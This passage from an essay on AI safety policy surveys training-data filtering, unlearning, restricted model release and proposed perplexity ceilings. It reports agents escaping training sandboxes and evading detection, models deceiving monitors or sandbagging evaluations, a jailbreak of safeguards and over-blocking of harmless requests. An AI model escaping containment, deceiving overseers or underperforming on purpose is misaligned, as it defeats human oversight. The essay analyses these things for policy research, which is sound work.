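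(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7,

or about two-thirds. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

This effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, though the models, tests and filters were all different. When Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter by lowering the score at which it rejected a document, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer can therefore use a stricter version of this filter to make a model safer, but the model becomes less useful, mostly to chemists and biologists.

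They also found that a classifier that does well in testing can fail in use. Their most accurate classifier correctly sorted nearly all of a set of sample documents written by a language model. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without filtering. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the samples.

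Filtering is simpler when the dangerous material is already labelled. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from a very wide range of living things. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* explains that its developers left out whole groups of viruses and other pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and made sure the model gave no useful answers about them. Researchers developing treatments for the diseases these pathogens cause presumably get less help from Evo 2. Wei, Siegel and Henderson warn in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that abilities removed in this way can partly return.

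### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training, so using it on an existing model means training again from the start, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. Unlearning is cheaper because it changes the existing model instead. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model so that its internal signals are scrambled when it processes text on a forbidden subject but stay much the same for other text.

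In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against people who could only type questions. Unlike filtering, it also kept the model from answering questions when the prompt contained the answer. But the effect wore off quickly with further training, including training for harmless purposes. Unlearning is therefore reasonable protection for a model that stays on a company's computers, but poor protection for one that anybody can download. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone, although no combination withstood every attack.

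A newer method is designed to train models so that dangerous knowledge can be removed later. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work with the company AE Studio on a model with a separate module for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, only the virology module changes. The developer can then delete that module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, each on or off, a single training run produces 16 versions of the model.

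Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did and didn't harm general performance. This held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show how well the models would do real work. They also warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

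### Working out what is missing

All these experiments measured what fairly small models had learned. A much stronger model might infer the missing facts, as Bostrom feared when he discussed an AI system that had information only about peptides. None of the experiments tested this directly.

Indirect evidence suggests that strong models can go well beyond their training data. No document described the attack on HAWK before Claude found it. The same is true of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In mathematics and cryptography, a capable enough system can find new results by reasoning and computing alone, so deleting documents on these subjects probably gives little lasting protection.

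Biology should be harder to rederive. The effect of a change to a virus depends on many accidents of evolution, and scientists usually learn about it by experiment. A model that has never seen the results would have to guess them or persuade someone to repeat the work. Physics is probably in between. Its basic equations are in textbooks, but engineers also need measurements of how real materials behave under extreme conditions, and governments keep some of these secret.

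This ranking is an inference from how people learn about each subject, not a measured result. Filtering may help a little even where a model can rederive a fact, because the model may need hours of calculation to work out a dangerous answer that it could otherwise have recalled in one reply. That gives a company more time to notice.

### Fusion without weapons physics

One module in Anthropic's experiment covered nuclear physics. Deleting it worked, which is evidence that developers can separate nuclear physics from the rest of what a model knows, at least in small models. But fusion engineers need nuclear physics. A developer who wanted a model to help with reactors but not bombs would have to separate the knowledge needed for each within nuclear physics, and the experiment didn't attempt that.

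O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis suggests this would be difficult. Filtering works best on precise facts from a small share of documents, such as laboratory results about particular viruses. A developer could remove some facts about weapons this way. But the general physics of hot, dense matter is spread across astronomy, energy research and ordinary textbooks, and removing all of it would leave a model of little use to anyone designing a reactor.

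How much the two subjects overlap also depends on the reactor. Much of what tokamak engineers need to know to hold a thin plasma steady has little to do with bombs. Laser fusion is closer to weapons physics because it suddenly squeezes a tiny pellet of fuel. The United States built its largest laser-fusion laboratory partly to study its nuclear weapons without exploding them. A filter might therefore work tolerably well for a company building tokamaks but badly for one using lasers.

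No such filter would make Wentworth's generator safe, since GPT-N would hand over the same plans without knowing enough to warn the user.

Removable modules might offer a way around this. A developer could give the public a version without the weapons module and keep a complete version to inspect every reactor design before the user receives it. The complete version would have the weapons knowledge needed for the inspection, but the public could not query it. Like Bengio's guard, it would check for danger without being asked. This would still depend on the complete version recognizing unfamiliar dangers and not being stolen.

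### Restricted release of Mythos and Fable

In its 2026 releases, Anthropic restricted access to dangerous knowledge rather than removing it from the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, went to about 150 organizations starting in April. In June the company launched two products built on a single model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable was for everyone, while Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of people who defend computer systems or run infrastructure. If a Fable user asked about certain risky subjects, the company's next-best model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

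Within days of the launch, Anthropic suspended both products to comply with a government order that cited national security, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. The products returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block undiscovered ones.

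By November Anthropic had upgraded both products and widened access to Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through verification programs. A legitimate virologist can therefore get much of the help that no one could have gotten if the training data had been filtered.

Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring, and had separately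 delayed training its next model.

The pause shows a weakness of controlling a model at the point of use. The filter has to improve whenever the model does, because any harmful request it misses becomes more dangerous. A company that can't improve its filters fast enough has to withhold the whole model, even though the great majority of its uses are harmless.

### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic said at the June launch that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so the safeguards must have wrongly blocked requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the rate could differ widely between users. A security engineer might trigger the safeguards every day, while someone planning a holiday almost never would.

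Most of the people a filter stops are probably innocent, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose that ten sessions in every million involve someone who means harm, and that the filter catches all ten. If it triggers in 5% of sessions, or 50,000 per million, only one trigger in 5,000 stops a dangerous person. Some of the other 49,990 will block requests that the company prefers to allow only from vetted users, but many will be mistakes.

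Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. The company still chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that some harmless work would still be blocked.

Comparing the two products gives the best measure of the lost usefulness, since they differ only in their safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on unrelated tasks. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack worked on the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. Sending a request to a weaker model can therefore introduce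 its own risk.

A five-point loss is small compared with the losses from some other limits, such as the impact penalty that removed most of the benefit of a coding agent's better solutions. Vetted users can also avoid the five-point loss.

### A vetted user with a fusion design

These measures might not have stopped the user in Wentworth's story. Fable's safeguards focus on subjects Anthropic already considers dangerous, such as cybersecurity and biology, so a request for a cheap home generator might not have triggered them. If it had, the user could have applied for full access and would have been a strong candidate.

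Wentworth called restricted access necessary but not sufficient because a vetted user can still publish a dangerous design in good faith. A company can use vetting to learn who its users are and what they intend, but in this case the danger comes from something the user doesn't know.

Restriction does reduce the number of times people roll Wentworth's dice. Suppose that 150 organizations have full access, and that each has a 1% chance of publishing a disastrous design without noticing. The chance that at least one does so is

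1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰,

or about 78%. If every organization were ten times more careful, the chance would fall to about 14%. A small group is much safer than the whole world, but 150 organizations are still enough that their carefulness matters a great deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that people's choices can change the risk of an AI disaster. Companies could act on this by checking what their vetted users publish as well as who they are. Anyone with access to the strongest model might have to submit a new design to outside specialists before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI showed similar restraint when they withheld their cryptographic findings, but they knew those findings were dangerous. A review rule would also have to cover designs that look safe, so it would delay much harmless research.

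### How far open-weight models trail

A company can restrict only its own model. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Amodei gave a similar estimate more recently, writing in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's 2026 post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was not writing about open-weight models specifically, but the best of them are Chinese. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on that post, thought Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because American companies had made it harder to train new models on the outputs of American models.

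If the lag is about a year, anyone will be able to download a model with the abilities Anthropic restricts today in about a year. That delay is useful in cybersecurity. Early access to Mythos has already helped defenders secure important software, and many of the flaws an equally strong model could find may be fixed by the time attackers have one. A year's delay would help less with the fusion bomb, because software updates can't protect against it.

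Filters and vetting also stop working once a model is open, since anyone who runs it can remove the filters and no company checks who is using it. Carefully filtering the training data would still offer some protection, but only if the model's developers had chosen to do it.

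## Competitors and shared ceilings on capability

A limit on an AI system constrains only the developer who adopts it. Even if a company removes weapons knowledge from its model, or builds nothing more general than a plasma controller, its rivals can still build whatever they like. If one company's GPT-N refuses to design garage fusion generators, Wentworth's user can ask another company's model, and the plans still go online a little later.

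### The safe-but-useless argument

Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. In the list of dangers that MIRI published, he complains that people keep proposing to use AI only for some task that seems safe. He thinks the task almost always either needs powerful and dangerous reasoning after all or does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous system. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

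His argument starts from the spread of chips and know-how. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this, because weaker and weaker groups would catch up unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. He concludes that while only a few developers have such systems, one of them has to use its system for a pivotal act that stops everyone else.

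Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, but chose it to slightly overestimate how powerful the system would have to be. A system that could do it would be far too powerful to be safe through weakness. If a weak system were enough, people could probably stop other AI developers today without AI. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. Yudkowsky concludes that no system weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, so he would also reject a proposal like the Provability Oracle.

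A simple formula shows how little one careful developer can achieve alone. Suppose the leader could build a dangerous system today but waits t months, while the closest rival is L months behind and doesn't wait at all. The world then gains

min(t, L)

months, meaning whichever of the two is shorter. If the lead is three months, a leader who waits three months buys as much time as one who waits forever. American companies may be 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but they seem to be much closer to one another, so L for any single company could be a matter of weeks.

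The formula supports Yudkowsky's claim that isolated restraint achieves little, but it doesn't show that a single dramatic act is the only alternative. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, partly because of treaties, inspections and promises of protection, all arranged without help from superhuman AI. AI is harder to police because software is easy to copy, but the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories that governments could inspect.

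### Systems strong enough to help

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. But he thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. For example, they could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risks clearly enough that people act on them, or use up the opportunities a hostile system would need to grow quickly.

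Computer security is the clearest example of using up opportunities. A hostile system might break into other people's machines to get more computing power, which would be harder if weaker systems had already helped people fix the flaws. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries and Anthropic's early release of Mythos to defenders both help in this way. Yudkowsky wouldn't count either as pivotal, because neither stops anyone from building a dangerous system, but they leave such a system with fewer flaws to exploit.

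Christiano also expects the help to arrive in time. He argues that before any system can easily overpower humanity with technology it invented, weaker systems will have transformed research or done serious harm in more ordinary ways. He also expects people to be able to check much of the research that AI systems produce, because he thinks judging a solution is far easier than finding one in almost every field. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 fit this view well, but mathematics is the field where checking is easiest. It would be much harder to check a reactor for hidden uses or to check a proposed solution to alignment.

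The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar hope in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He writes of a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are strong enough to improve safety a great deal but too weak to get past people's precautions and take over. Developers might pass through this range too quickly to benefit from it, so he also wants what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

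If the sweet spot is w units of capability wide and capability grows by v units a year, developers spend w/v years in it, so halving the speed doubles the time. Holding back only delays the danger, as Yudkowsky says, but a delay is worth having if people use it to make AI safer.

Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A system has to be quite capable before it can behave well just to fool its makers. He reasons that if deception emerges at a typical level of capability for an alignment problem, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems have begun to deceive. Researchers would have to study those problems in systems that were trying to mislead them.

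By 2026, there seemed to be little or no room for the systems some people hope for, which would be strong enough to help but too weak to deceive anyone. In the same months that AI systems were producing new mathematics, agents were escaping their containment and trying to avoid detection, as Bengio reported. Carlsmith's idea fits this evidence better, because it requires only that systems be too weak to take over, and these agents deceived people without taking over.

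### Loss and perplexity

To stay in a sweet spot between safety and usefulness, developers need a way to measure their models' capability, and they all have to stop at about the same level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He therefore suggests that developers compare their models by how well they predict.

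A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To test it, developers use text that the model didn't see in training and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is

e^L.

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, so its loss would be 0 and its perplexity 1. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which makes its perplexity e^0.99, or 2.69. On average, it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.69 equally likely options. That corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct token.

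overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's other figures. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or a perplexity of 2.48. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.14, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity is then almost exactly 2, so the model is about as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens.

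These small differences matter more than they seem to. OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

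Part of the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

### Pachocki's ceiling and OpenAI's two principles

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", set by perplexity together with other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then agree on a new limit and a new milestone. Pachocki expects the main methods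 of checking a model's aims to work less well as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, built on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

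In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, because a limit that moves only when developers have better safeguards can still hold them back for years. But somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a company that judges its own has a strong incentive to approve them, especially when it thinks a rival is about to do the same.

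The essay also disagrees with Wentworth about what alignment can achieve. He expected a well-aligned system to let people have impressive designs safely. Altman and Brockman want a ceiling on capability even for perfectly aligned systems, because one "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A person who asked an aligned GPT-N whether a reactor design was safe would still have to trust the answer.

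### Different abilities at the same loss

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the loss figures for his own company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds it flawed as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Afterwards, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

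*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports how Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show the size of this gap. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
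| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling of 0.89 would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which is weaker. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum. That makes it poorly suited to setting a ceiling, which is meant to guarantee that a model can't do more than a certain amount.

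According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all the progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's pretraining loss, it could have kept the agreement and still built most of what it built.

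Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a ceiling would leave. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and its release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of the period, which were also getting better at prediction, improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is

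6.9/13.3 = 0.52,

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So if closed models behave the same way, a perplexity ceiling could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Testing on code or on ordinary web text made little difference, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice to test only on code.

Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. None of the developers he studied was working under a ceiling. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put the money and staff into later training, and might raise scores by more than 6.9 points a year. But later training might need better pretrained models to keep producing gains. The estimate is useful mainly because it puts a number on a vague worry. Even progress at half speed would double the time spent in Carlsmith's sweet spot.

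### Setting and enforcing a ceiling

Even a ceiling on pretraining alone needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Per-token loss isn't, because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. One splits the passage into 100 tokens, so its average loss is 0.90. The other splits it into 130, so its average is 0.69, and it appears to have crossed Pachocki's next window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive rule would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment is easy. The mathematics is easy, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, but a company that would lose from a careless rule still has to notice the problem and argue for the change.

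Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. Some text is unpredictable to any reader, so the floor is above zero. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss, but only a quarter if the floor were 0.3. A capability ceiling at a loss of 0.70 could therefore be close to the lowest possible loss or still well above it.

Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit by raising a model's loss without making it much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Whenever a Z comes next, the model gives it a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is the loss. A company could cheat less obviously by training its model to give a rare symbol a probability of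 e⁻¹⁰⁰. If that symbol makes up one token in every 1,000, the average loss rises by about 100/1,000, or 0.1. A model that should score 0.70 would then score 0.80, and its users would hardly notice the difference.

Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and could bring out abilities the company had hidden by giving the model extra training. Honest changes to training would be harder to judge. If a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, the model's loss on the ordinary test may get worse even if the company isn't cheating.

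A ceiling could make models less safe at a given level of ability. Kaplan expects companies that can't improve pretraining to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims that people didn't intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training. The company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could avoid some of this risk by limiting reinforcement learning too.

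Researchers at a company under a ceiling would keep finding better training methods that the company couldn't yet use. If the ceiling rose, or the company broke its promise, it could apply them all at once and reach roughly the capability it would have had without the ceiling. A developer that had made no promise could also get the methods through theft or a leak. This is a modern form of Yudkowsky's point that joint restraint fails unless software stops improving. Larsen and colleagues respond that such a stockpile is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They would also like to limit research on training methods.

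They still support a perplexity ceiling, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. The industry could correct the ceiling's faults over time, and any agreed standard would make others easier to add. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably help build even stronger ones while the ceiling remained in force.

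Kaplan would replace the single ceiling with several measures. Companies would track a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what people fear, but each has problems. A capability score is an average, so it can't show whether a model is unusually good at one dangerous thing. A model that can evade monitors may also be able to do badly on purpose when tested for that ability.

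Governments could limit computing power instead, since inspectors can count chips without agreeing on a tokenizer or trusting a model's answers. But developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, so a ceiling at that figure might have allowed most of them. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, nevertheless prefers compute caps to perplexity limits, because limits on finished models let companies go on accumulating better algorithms. To prevent that, a cap would have to cover the computing power companies use for research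 as well as for their largest training runs.

### What pauses have cost

Companies have already tried holding back on their own. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki's position in September as a promise that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models when necessary, whatever others did, and a warning that it couldn't solve the problem alone. That month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost" and uses the episode to argue for shared rules that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

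In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Larsen, Lifland and Westover belong, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or roughly ten hours for each week of delay.

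One would expect an effect this small from a company acting alone. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, so its researchers could keep improving the methods they would use in January, and its rivals didn't have to wait at all. The estimate also suggests the public lost very little. If dangerous abilities arrive two or three days later, the useful ones probably do too, so anyone who thinks delays in AI cause deaths has little reason to object to this one.

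Only Anthropic loses the six weeks, while everyone shares the 2 or 3 days. A shared pause would look better because no participant would fall behind the others or fill the gap left by a cautious company. It would still last only as long as the participants' lead over everyone else, so an agreement among American companies alone might last 6 to 12 months.

### A ceiling above fusion design

The ideal ceiling would let AI systems design fusion generators but stop them before they became dangerous. If u is the capability needed for the useful work and d is the capability at which the danger begins, the ceiling c has to satisfy

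u ≤ c < d.

Whether such a c exists depends on which danger the ceiling is meant to prevent. Altman and Brockman mainly worry about losing control of AI, and for that danger such a c may well exist. Designing a reactor takes a great deal of physics, but it doesn't obviously require the ability to deceive every monitor or outwit a government, so a system could conceivably be able to do the first without being able to do the others.

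For weapons, the order may be reversed. Engineers designed thermonuclear bombs in the 1950s, but more than 70 years later nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. A model that could explain an existing weapon would probably need less ability than one that could invent a garage generator. If so, no ceiling on general capability could allow the invention while preventing the explanation, and a developer would have to remove the weapons knowledge or restrict access to it. In Wentworth's story, u and d are the same because the plans for the generator contain most of the plans for the bomb.

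In mathematics, useful and dangerous abilities arrived close together. The proofs and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 came within a few months of each other, so there was no obvious level at which a ceiling would allow the useful ability and block the dangerous one.

Even if models become useful at a higher loss than the one at which they become dangerous, developers have to find that gap in advance. Commenting on OpenAI's loss figures, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody can say at what loss a model could produce a working reactor design, or whether an agent that no monitor can follow would appear first. Developers would have to lower the loss in small steps and test each model thoroughly before continuing, which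 could work only for dangers that somebody thinks to test for.

A ceiling on loss would also become less safe over time, because improvements in later training would make models with the same loss more capable. If developers left a margin of 10 points on the capability index, it would last nine months at the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov found for the best open-weight models, or about 17 months at 6.9 points a year, the rate for models with the same perplexity. A margin of 10 is not especially large, since GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the index. Developers would have to lower the ceiling regularly to maintain that margin.

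Fusion research could continue under such a ceiling, because it wouldn't apply to the narrow systems that engineers already use. A network that controls magnetic coils doesn't predict text, so it has no perplexity. Companies could stop improving their general models and still develop better plasma controllers, turbulence simulators and stellarator designs. The ceiling would also exempt a drug-design model that someone had repurposed to propose poisons.
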